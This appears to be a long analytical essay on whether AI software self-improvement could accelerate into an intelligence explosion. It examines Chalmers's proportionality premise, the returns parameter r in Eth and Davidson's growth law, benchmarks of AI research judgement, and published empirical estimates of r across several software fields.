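The full premise contains the word "always", so a single shortfall makes it false. The parameter version replaces "always" with a threshold. The parameter, r, describes returns over some range of software levels, and it can change. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall as software approaches physical limits, though an explosion could already have gone a long way by then. They also think governments and companies might hold progress close to r = 1 by slowing research when it seems too fast and removing barriers when it seems too slow.

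The law already includes diminishing returns, so pointing them out is not an objection to it. Even at r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last. A critic has to argue that the difficulty rises faster than this, or soon will. The threshold is also less dramatic than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold improvement takes 9.7 months at r = 1.01 and 10.3 months at r = 0.99, although growth is hyperbolic only in the first case.

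## Whether returns above one state the same claim as the premise

The proportionality premise compares two designers, while the claim that r is above 1 compares growth in software with growth in the research behind it. The two claims are nearly the same if "design capacity" means the software level a designer can reach in a fixed time. With no time limit, either can be true while the other is false. Neither Chalmers nor Eth and Davidson make this comparison, but it follows from their definitions.

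### Design capacity with a deadline

Strict tracking, the exact form of the premise, requires that a designer twice as good as another can create a system at least twice as good. Equivalently, the better designer must improve on itself by at least as large a factor as the worse one does:

G′(a)/G(a) ≥ G′(b)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b)

Let G be the software level, A, and let a "designer" be the whole workforce of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of hardware. Treating a workforce as one designer is not much of a stretch, since Chalmers's own chain starts with humanity as AI₀. Suppose that each designer works for a time T without upgrading itself, and that its successor then takes over. Its research effort during that time is constant and, as in Eth and Davidson's model, proportional to A. The next step is to add up the growth law over the period, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs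 Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, does for research effort in general. The successor's level, A′, is then given by

A′^β = A^β + βkT · A^λ

where k now includes the amount of hardware. Dividing both sides by A^β gives

(A′/A)^β = 1 + βkT · A^(λ−β)

The ratio A′/A is the factor by which a designer improves on itself. It rises with the designer's level if λ is greater than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, strict tracking holds exactly when r is at least 1. This result holds for any deadline. It also holds if designers upgrade themselves as they go, because their proportional growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β) too.

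The table compares a designer at level 100, which can reach 110 by the deadline, with a designer at level 200 given the same time. It assumes that λ is 1.

| r | Designer at 100 reaches | Designer at 200 reaches | Ratio of the two products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 210 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 110 | 220 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 110 | 229 | 2.08 |

The premise requires a ratio of at least 2, so it fails only in the top row.

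At r = 1 every generation gains the same percentage, as in Chalmers's chain of steady 10 percent gains. The premise is therefore true in the borderline case, where progress is exponential but doesn't accelerate. A software intelligence explosion requires the slightly stronger condition that r is above 1. At r = 2, the first three generations gain 10, 10.5 and 11.1 percent, and Chalmers thought such increasing returns possible.

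These chains never reach infinity in finite time, however high r is. Ord proves this for any feedback loop in which each generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, because only finitely many generations fit into a finite period and each adds a finite amount. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, likewise find that a fixed delay before new software is used prevents infinite growth in finite time in the models they examine. Such a minimum time or delay therefore removes the point at which software would become infinitely good in the continuous model. The threshold stays at r = 1, and growth above it still outpaces any exponential.

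The match between the two claims depends on growth following a power law. In that case r is the same at every level, so comparing one pair of designers settles whether the premise holds for all of them. If r varies, the premise holds across a range of levels only if r stays at 1 or above throughout, at least for short deadlines. Ord gives an example in which no constant r fits. Each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from each other. The growth rate keeps rising, so the premise holds, but it rises so slowly that returns approach 1.

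### Design capacity without a deadline

Chalmers sets no time limit on what a designer "has the capacity to create", which makes the premise empty under the growth law. A designer that works forever at constant effort eventually passes every finite level, whatever the value of r. For example, with r = 0.5, a designer at level 100 that can gain 10 percent in a year would reach level 10,000 after about 47,600 years without upgrading itself. Every designer's capacity is therefore infinite, and none is proportionately greater than another's.

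If software has a ceiling, the premise fails for a different reason. Suppose no software can exceed level 1,000. Given unlimited time, designers at levels 100 and 200 can both get as close to 1,000 as they like. The better designer is twice as good but its best product is no better, so the premise is false. Yet r could be 3 over most of the range below 1,000, and software progress could accelerate until the software neared the ceiling.

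The limit might also lie in the designer's skill, so that extra time doesn't help beyond a certain point. This is probably closest to what Chalmers had in mind, and on this reading either claim, the premise or that r is above one, can be true without the other. Suppose that every designer can create a system 10 percent better than itself, but that each generation takes three times as long as the one before. The premise holds for every generation, but if the first takes a year, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations and about 120 billion trillion years. In the growth law, this slowdown corresponds to an r of about 0.08.

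Suppose that the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, and that each generation takes a quarter as long as the last, so the first takes a year, the second three months and the third about three weeks. Growth speeds up from 10 percent per year to 20 and then 40, and someone fitting the growth law would infer returns well above 1. But the premise already fails for AI₁, and the chain stops after 16 months at about level 121.

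Whether the premise includes a time limit depends on what counts as a capacity. Chalmers writes in a footnote that a shortage of resources might either prevent designers from using a capacity or mean that they never had it, and that the difference "will not matter much". But it matters a great deal when the scarce resource is time. If lack of time only prevents a designer from using a capacity, the premise has no deadline and implies nothing about r. If a designer that needs a million years lacks the relevant capacity, the premise has a deadline and amounts to r being at least 1. The version with a deadline is more useful for Chalmers's purposes, because he would not need a separate assumption about speed.

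### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

Critics of the intelligence explosion often appeal to diminishing returns, but they use the phrase for three different things: improvements that each take more research than the last, progress that slows, and gains that shrink towards a ceiling. The examples below again assume that λ is 1 and that research effort is proportional to the software level.

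Each improvement takes more research than the last. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. But r can still be above 1 when improvements get harder. At r = 2, each doubling of the software level takes 41 percent more research than the one before, so the eleventh doubling takes 32 times as much research as the first. By then the workforce is 1,024 times as productive, so it finishes the eleventh doubling in 1/32 of the time the first one took.

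The evidence Thorstad cites on research productivity shows diminishing returns of this kind. But in computer chips, his main example, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so the returns were about 5.

**Slowing progress.** When r is below 1, each doubling of the software level takes longer than the last, but there is no ceiling. In the long run, the level grows as a power of time, t^(r/(1−r)), which is slower than any exponential. At r = 0.75 the exponent is 3. If software first doubles in about three months, it reaches 8 times its starting level after one year, 27 times after two years and 1,000 times after nine.

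Benthall's argument requires progress to slow, since it gives linear growth, or r = 0.5. The "complexity brake" that Walsh cites also requires slowing progress. Thorstad's argument requires at least that much, because he denies that growth will keep accelerating.

Linear growth would refute the version of the premise that has a deadline, but not Chalmers's conclusion. Software that became twice as good in the first month and kept improving by the same amount each month would be a hundred times better after about eight years. If that were enough for superintelligence, it would arrive well within the decades Chalmers allows.

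The software level has a ceiling if gains shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite amount, as in the chain of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent gains, which never gets past level 121.4. If every generation takes the same amount of research, doubling cumulative research from one generation's worth to two yields 0.07 doublings of the software level. The next three doublings of research yield 0.05, 0.02 and 0.001. In a chain like this, r is below 1 and falls towards zero.

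McDermott's and Walsh's arguments about shrinking gains both require a ceiling, and evidence of slowing progress would not establish one. The growth law cannot produce a ceiling while r is constant and positive, because diminishing returns in the law never stop growth. Ord points out that this is a by-product of using a simple power law, and that other equations easily produce a plateau. A critic who expects a ceiling is therefore disputing the law's form or range, not just the value of r.

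Aleksander's objection about design capacity requires only an r below 1 if he means that superintelligence won't arrive by a given date. If he means that it will never arrive, the objection also requires a ceiling.

### The dispute over harder doublings

Two online discussions of Thorstad's work show how easily these meanings are confused. On his blog, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder to bring about than the last, then "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even if self-improving AI systems eventually do all AI research. A commenter on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, said this is wrong but added that the paper avoids the mistake. In many coherent models, the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty of improving them, so progress accelerates even though every doubling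 is harder.

The reader is right if "harder" means that each doubling takes more research than the last. At r = 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more research than the last but 29 percent less time. Thorstad's statement is true if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, but that is a much stronger assumption. It is also true if "harder" means that each doubling takes the researchers available at the time longer, but that definition already includes the slowdown the statement is supposed to establish.

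The same reader thought that the best arguments for an explosion don't depend on an analysis of intelligence. If investment in AI research lowers the price of a researcher-year of work fast enough, the amount of research could grow hyperbolically. The reader conceded that this establishes only that AI will supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour, not that it will be orders of magnitude smarter than people. Eth and Davidson make much the same substitution when they replace intelligence with the software level.

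Thorstad himself replied about diminishing returns in a different discussion, under Harris's *Summary* (2024), another post about the paper. On 22 May 2024 Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI, who said he had read only the summary, objected that hyperbolic growth can occur even with strong diminishing returns to innovation. Thorstad answered the same day that the paper does not call diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, and that "of course they aren't", because stronger growth assumptions can compensate. He had listed diminishing returns as one of five reasons for scepticism, then asked for an argument strong enough to overcome all five.

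That description of the paper is fair and includes the concession that diminishing returns to research do not alone rule out an explosion. But "strengthen the growth assumptions" makes the other side's position sound more arbitrary than it is. In the growth law, research effort rises because AI does the research and better software lets the same hardware do more of it. This assumption has a rationale beyond offsetting diminishing returns. It could be false, but researchers can test it and estimate whether the resulting growth in effort is large enough.

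Two days later Sevilla argued that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. He wrote that even on weaker assumptions, growth could be up to ten times faster than in today's leading economies. Thorstad replied that the paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He also distinguished *accelerating* growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, from *accelerated* growth, in which it has jumped to a higher level. The tenfold increase Sevilla described would be accelerated growth.

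Thorstad's distinction is sound, and r expresses it well. When AI takes over research from people, effort may jump, and growth will jump with it, whatever r is. But r determines whether growth then speeds up or slows down. Suppose software has been doubling every six months, the takeover initially makes progress ten times faster, and r is 0.75. The first doubling takes 18 days, and each later one takes 26 percent longer than the one before. Because progress keeps slowing, this is not a singularity by Thorstad's definition. But software still improves about a thousandfold in the 21 months before the pace returns to a doubling every six months, compared with about elevenfold at the old pace.

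For this reason, people who accept the same growth curve may disagree about whether it is a singularity. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in the same discussion that the hypothesis could mean that the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade. An economy that jumped to 26 percent annual growth would meet that definition without accelerating any further.

### Changing the scale

The value of r, like the truth of the premise, depends on the choice of measure. Suppose that r is 1.5 on the usual scale, where doubling the software level doubles the research that fixed hardware can do. Someone else might record the square root of that level, so that software at 100 scores 10 and software at 400 scores 20. On this scale, a doubling of cumulative research produces only 0.75 doublings of the score. Anyone who compared 0.75 with the threshold of 1 would predict a fizzle.

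The mistake is to change the scale for software without also changing the conversion from software into research effort. That conversion has its own exponent, γ (gamma), such that effort is proportional to A^γ. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, assume by default that γ is 1, and Eth and Davidson's model does the same. With γ included, the proportional growth rate of software is proportional to A^(γλ−β), so progress accelerates if

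γ × r > 1

On the square-root scale, doubling the score means quadrupling the usual software level, so research effort also quadruples and γ is 2. The product of γ and r is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, as before, so the prediction is the same on both scales.

Tadepalli makes this point for a model in which efficiency, the research obtained from a unit of computing power, is a power of the technology level. The technology level has no natural units, so data can determine its exponents only up to a common scale. The combined return, which corresponds to γ × r, doesn't depend on that scale. Its distance from 1 determines how much the growth rate of technology changes with each 1 percent increase in cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work. In the units where γ is 1, a return of 1.5 raises the growth rate by 0.5 percent and a return of 0.75 lowers it by 0.25 percent.

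The premise also holds under some changes of scale. If one designer is twice as good as another and its product is 2.08 times as good as the other's product, taking square roots gives ratios of 1.41 for the designers and 1.44 for the products, so the products' ratio is still larger. The same is true for any other positive power. On a logarithmic scale, the premise fails at r = 1, where every designer improves on itself by the same percentage, but it can hold at r = 2. In base-10 logarithms, the designer at 200 is 1.151 times as good as the one at 100, and its product is 1.156 times as good as the other's.

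Ord finds a similar pattern for growth over time. Measuring a quantity's logarithm instead of the quantity itself can change whether the growth outpaces every exponential, but not whether it becomes infinite in finite time.

The product of γ and r stays the same when software is measured on a logarithmic scale, although neither factor is constant on that scale. At level 100 on the original scale, an r of 1 becomes about 0.22 and a γ of 1 becomes about 4.6, and their product is still 1. The units of software cancel out because the product is the number of times research effort doubles when cumulative research doubles, and both are amounts of research.

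This works only for a change of units. If the amount of research that AI contributes really does grow more slowly than software improves, γ is lower and r has to be higher to make up for it. Li and colleagues show, for example, that the threshold moves if AI researchers divert effort to other work, so that the share left for software research falls as a power of the software level, A. If that share falls as A^(−0.2), γ drops from 1 to 0.8, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1.25. Predicting an explosion therefore requires an estimate of how much research each improvement in software adds, as well as an estimate of r.

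## Whether a better AI counts as proportionally more researchers

Estimates of r come from research that people did. To apply them to AI, the models assume that doubling the software level also doubles research effort, which means the conversion exponent γ is 1. Progress accelerates only if γ × r is above 1, so a low γ can prevent acceleration even when r is above 1.

Suppose r is 1.4 and λ is 1, so that each doubling of the software level takes 64 percent more research than the one before. If γ is 1, the AI workforce does twice as much research per month after each doubling, and the next doubling takes 18 percent less time. If γ is 0.6, the workforce does only 52 percent more, and the next doubling takes 8 percent longer. Progress accelerates only if the product of γ and r exceeds 1, so with r at 1.4, γ has to exceed 0.71.

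In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, γ corresponds to the effect of better software on an AI's capabilities multiplied by the effect of higher capabilities on research effort. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score of general ability, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, and is rising. Taken at face value, this makes γ × r about 0.6. But the 9 percent describes AI that assists people, while γ concerns AI that does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also think the relation between capability and research effort is poorly understood, because it depends on "the returns to intelligence".

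### More copies, faster copies and smarter copies

Better software can let the same hardware run more copies of an AI researcher, faster copies or smarter ones. If it runs more copies, proportionality follows almost directly from arithmetic. Ord writes AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the labour. Doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of progress, but the growth law already allows for that through λ.

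Doubling researchers' speed helps more than doubling their number, because faster researchers don't have to coordinate with anyone new. Davidson and Houlden consider an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. With their median assumptions, the extra researchers make software progress 2.8 times faster, and the higher speed makes it a further 5.5 times faster. Both figures are far below 30, partly because the computing power for experiments stays fixed. In this model, one doubling of speed accelerates progress about as much as 1.7 doublings of the number of copies.

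Smarter copies can't be counted this way, because a model that solves harder problems than its predecessor is not equivalent to any obvious number of predecessors. The claim that research effort rises in proportion to a model's ability is close to Chalmers's original premise that better systems are proportionally better designers. Thorstad's objection that intelligence is not the same as design capacity also applies here.

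One way around that objection is to count only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues do this in a version of their model that separates "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so they might accelerate while the broad ones lag, for example if broad progress depends on data that is hard to obtain. Chalmers had this gap in mind when he distinguished the capacity that amplifies itself from the capacities people care about.

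Numbers also can't always make up for missing ability. Tadepalli models efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a unit of computing power provides, separately from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If that share is s and people do the rest, then even unlimited AI labour cannot raise total research above

L / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the human research labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's value for σ of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times L if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times L if it can do 90 percent. As the company adds copies, research effort approaches this limit and γ falls towards zero. A γ near 1 for copies therefore presupposes AI that can do every research task.

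Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that shows how much can depend on the quality of the AIs. He suggests that a millionfold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The increases in number and speed multiply to 4,000, which is about a million to the power of 0.6, so γ would be about 0.6 if the extra capability added nothing. Davidson and Houlden's model gives speed more weight, but this raises γ only to about 0.67. With an r of 1.4, progress would slow down at either value, and only the gain in capability could make it accelerate.

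### Converting capability into copies

Eth and Davidson express a gain in ability as an equivalent increase in the number of copies, so research effort is proportional to software by definition and they need no separate γ. The uncertainty is then in r, because estimating it still requires working out how many doublings a given gain in ability is worth.

Davidson and Houlden start from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Doubling training efficiency lets a developer train a model with twice the effective compute. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings of the number of copies would be as useful as this improvement. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2, which raises r from 1.4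 to 2.8. Leaving r at 1.4 and setting γ to 2 would give the same result.

Davidson and Houlden then make several other adjustments, most of them downward, and arrive at a median r of 1.2. Since these adjustments are all proportional, the median scales with the conversion factor. A factor of 1.7 would have given about 1.0, and a factor of 2.5 about 1.5. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth only one doubling of copies, the median would be 0.6. They call their assumptions about this conversion "speculative", yet the conversion alone can determine whether their median case starts with acceleration or a slowdown.

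The human studies are also a doubtful guide. They can show how much more a top researcher achieves than an average one, but an intelligence explosion depends on the value of abilities beyond the human range. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person had the same limitation. The conversion factor improves on that example because it is a definite number that better evidence could correct.

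### The duplicated researcher

When Kirk-Giannini shared *Rebooting the Singularity* online, a reader objected to its default assumption that γ is 1, because doubling a chatbot's training or thinking time does not make its results twice as good. OpenAI's figures show that accuracy rises linearly only if computing power grows exponentially. The reader added that running two identical AI systems is unlike hiring two researchers, who bring different ideas, training and experience.

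Kirk-Giannini replied that accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison, because duplicated AI researchers would work on many tasks in parallel. Kirk-Giannini then imagined a leading company that could either make n copies of Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher there, or hire n more engineers. The copies would start with only Ava's ideas and background, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, as engineers often do. New hires come from a limited talent pool, so the more the company hires, the further they fall below Ava's standard. Kirk-Giannini conceded that γ is not 1 by definition, but was confident that it is about 1 for AI with the flexibility of a human researcher.

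The reader accepted that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. The reader argued that a large company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of Ava's blind spots, whereas science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement. The reader also doubted that five instances of a chatbot would produce ideas five times as good as those from one.

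The objection about accuracy is weak when applied to copies, because a second copy doesn't have to improve on the first one's answer. It can run a different experiment. The objection is stronger when applied to smarter systems, whose advantage has to come from better answers. Ava doesn't help with that case, since every copy is exactly as able as the original.

Shared blind spots would lower γ only if the damage grew with the number of copies. If they halved an all-Ava company's output at any size, doubling the number of Avas would still double its research effort, and γ would still be 1. The more serious possibility is that identical researchers duplicate each other's work more than different ones do. The growth law accounts for duplicated work through λ, but a λ based on human research reflects duplication among people who differ from one another. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6. If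 the corresponding exponent for identical copies were 0.4, their effort would count as their number raised to the power 0.67 (0.4 divided by 0.6), and an r of 1.4 would no longer be enough for acceleration.

A company could reduce the overlap by giving copies different training or by using several models, so 0.4 may be too pessimistic. Neither side offered a measurement. The Ava argument makes γ = 1 a reasonable default for copies of a system that can already do everything a researcher does, but not for improvements in ability.

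### Research judgement as a parameter

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues model the quality of AI researchers directly in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Their AI Futures Model treats coding separately from "research taste", or skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Because computing power limits the number of experiments, improvements in coding matter less and less. In the fastest scenarios, taste usually drives the acceleration.

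The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity": each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last through better taste alone, without better coding or more computing power. It happens if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This is another form of the condition that γ × r exceeds 1, with γ now describing how the value of an experiment rises as AI improves. The AI Futures Model is therefore closer to Chalmers's premise than a model in which identical researchers multiply. But its parameters are not necessarily better founded, since the forecasters say that only some of the values rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

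### Tests of research judgement

Direct tests could replace some of the guesses, but research judgement is hard to score. In *TastyBench*, an early attempt from December 2025, models had to predict from summaries which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the developers suspect that citations are a poor proxy for research judgement.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion instead. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave clearly different scores. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48 percent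 at low effort. The other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

These results measure agreement with experts about which proposals look good, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The experts' own agreement was only 53 percent before the discussions and filtering, so the 77 percent applies to the cases they found clearest. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

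Some of the models' errors also had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt. Even without these problems, a score of 60 percent could not be converted into an equivalent number of average researchers, so TASTE cannot be used to estimate γ.

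*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer by measuring judgement in units of computing power. It set eight AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote and ran the code in every run. Each run had up to 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

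Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing power used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Models were therefore getting much faster at reaching results of a given quality, but the best quality they could reach was improving more slowly. Forecasts would differ greatly depending on which trend they used.

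A model can beat experts in TasteVal and still do poorly on TASTE because the two tests cover different parts of judgement. TasteVal fixes the problem and gives a reliable score after each experiment, so a model can correct its mistakes, whereas in TASTE it has to recognise a promising direction without trying it. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four tasks without telling the models how the scoring worked. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although neither drop was statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions they checked for originality contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this is weak evidence that the models lacked an ability the experts had.

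Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier had recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI, whereas Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model imply a doubling about every 8 points. Substituting their figure for his raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent. The higher probability assumes that the trend continues, that it also holds for the much larger experiments at leading companies, and that the untested parts of taste, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast. A higher score on a capability index may also not bring a matching gain in research ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

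Jaffe and Sherburn also added their estimate to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which had left research taste out. If AI runs the whole laboratory, the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining across most of the range of returns to researcher quality that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments account for more than about 30 percent of spending.

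## What measurements say about the returns

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a kind of software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. The main published estimates for particular fields run from about 0.8 to 3.5, and most of their uncertainty ranges include the threshold of 1. Forecasters have to adjust these estimates before applying them to AI that does research on fixed hardware, and several of the adjustments are guesses.

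### Dividing one growth rate by another

Computer vision is a simple example. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) starts from an estimate that the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or 1.33 doublings a year. It measures research effort by the number of people who published on the subject, which by its figures doubled about every 13 months, or 0.92 doublings a year. Dividing 1.33 by 0.92 gives an r of about 1.45.

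Under the growth law, this ratio equals r as long as software and research effort both grow at steady rates. Researchers can then count the people working at the time instead of all the research done so far. If the pace of progress is changing, the ratio can be far from r.

Both growth rates are hard to measure. A measure of research effort on chess programs could include only the developers of the leading programs, or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. Faster growth in effort lowers the estimate of r, so the choice of whom to count can move the estimate across the threshold. Efficiency is hard to measure because any single figure averages over many problems, and a new algorithm may save a great deal of computing power on large problems and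 very little on small ones.

### Estimates for five fields

The table gives results for the five kinds of software Erdil and colleagues studied. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints. The last column is the simple ratio of growth rates.

| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval | Simple ratio |
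|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Running the program | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Training the model | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Use of practice data | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Running the program | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Running the program | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.51 |

Chess has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues took 255 measurements of playing strength from the public record of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted strength into efficiency using the known benefit of extra computing power, counting a gain of about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests contributors ran each day to check proposed changes. They then fitted a version of the growth law that allows for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the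 one in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network.

The result was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives the interval in the table. The estimate is a little over one standard error below 1, so it does not rule out returns high enough for acceleration. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives chess more weight than the other fields and calls the chess result weak evidence against an explosion.

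Even in the chess data, the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Contributors may run more tests when they see promising ideas, in which case progress partly drives effort. The tests also use computing power, so this r is not purely a return to people's work.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement over several years. They used Bayesian inference, starting with a range of plausible values for r and narrowing it with data. The starting range was centred on 1, with a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. A single growth rate narrowed this range a great deal but was not enough to test whether the growth law was the right model. The starting range also affected the results, and all four central estimates are closer to 1 than the simple ratios are.

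Some of the growth rates are rough. The one for SAT solvers is based on a paper that found algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. Erdil and colleagues took the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and assumed that algorithmic efficiency had doubled at the same rate. SAT solving is the only field whose interval lies entirely above 1, but the interval does not include the uncertainty in the assumed doubling time for algorithms.

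The estimates also measure different things. If software progress lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, the relevant quantity is the efficiency of running a model. The computer vision estimate measures the efficiency of training a model, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much practice a system needs to learn a task. Epoch AI acknowledges that neither matches the quantity in the model of the feedback loop, so a value above 1 in either estimate does not have its usual meaning.

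Erdil and colleagues also re-examined the data that Bloom and colleagues had used for the US economy as a whole and estimated r at about 0.25, close to the original 0.32. But research effort and productivity had both risen so steadily that the data could barely separate their effects. For estimating λ and β individually, 66 years of data contained about as much information as three independent observations. The data could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

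Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other cases in Bloom and colleagues' study, which is Thorstad's main evidence that ideas get harder to find. If the link between measured effort and progress is this uncertain, the data only weakly support either steeply diminishing returns or a precise value of r.

### How the method changes the answer

The estimated returns to research on the chess engine Stockfish depend heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, which gives a simple ratio of 2.4. The full model gives 0.825 from the same data, so only the simple ratio implies that progress would accelerate.

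The estimates differ because the simple ratio assumes that growth in effort can sustain the observed pace of improvement. With an r of 0.825, growth of 23 percent a year in testing would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Stockfish improved almost three times as fast. According to the fitted model, it was still making relatively easy early gains, and its pace was falling.

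Kirk-Giannini and Davidson ran into this problem in a draft of *Rebooting the Singularity*. A reader who checked the figures against the original paper noticed that the draft gave r for linear programming as 1.51, whereas the central estimate is 1.08. The lower end of an interval was also wrong, at 0.082 instead of 0.82. Kirk-Giannini accepted that there were two errors but said that 1.51 was correct, because the draft was meant to use the simple ratios. The errors were the interval and the figure for reinforcement learning, for which the draft gave the Bayesian estimate of 1.58 instead of the simple ratio of 1.66.

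These corrections are small, but the choice of method behind them matters. Kirk-Giannini preferred the simple ratios because they seemed less likely to contain errors from the choice of model. Erdil and colleagues argue the opposite, that the simple ratio relies on the same growth law, so it has the same problems if the law is wrong, plus others of its own. The chess result supports their view. For linear programming, the simple ratio makes acceleration look fairly secure, while the Bayesian estimate puts r barely above the threshold, with an interval that extends far below it.

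### From past research to AI research

In 2025, Eth and Davidson used the central estimates for these five fields and added a rough one for algorithms in general. For large problems, the efficiency of the median class of algorithm had improved by 28 percent a year, while US programming jobs and the number of computer science degrees had both grown by around 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

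They then raised their estimate for two reasons. First, techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and methods that let a model think faster add to the gains from training. They guessed that including these might raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, efficiency figures do not fully capture new capabilities, which might plausibly raise r by another factor of two. Their best guess was then that r is between 1 and 4. Applying both factors in full to the computer vision estimate would give 5.6, so their range allows for smaller adjustments or lower starting points.

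Finally, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, and an explosion on fixed hardware would happen without that growth. They had no measurement of the size of this effect. The starting estimates come from data, but both increases and the final reduction are judgements. The reduction alone moves the bottom of the range from the threshold to well below it.

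Davidson and Houlden made a similar series of adjustments one at a time, which makes it easier to see where the numbers come from.

| Reason for the adjustment | Calculation | r afterwards | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | None | 1.4 | Data |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments, studies of people and judgement |
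| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers can no longer move to ever larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Judgement |

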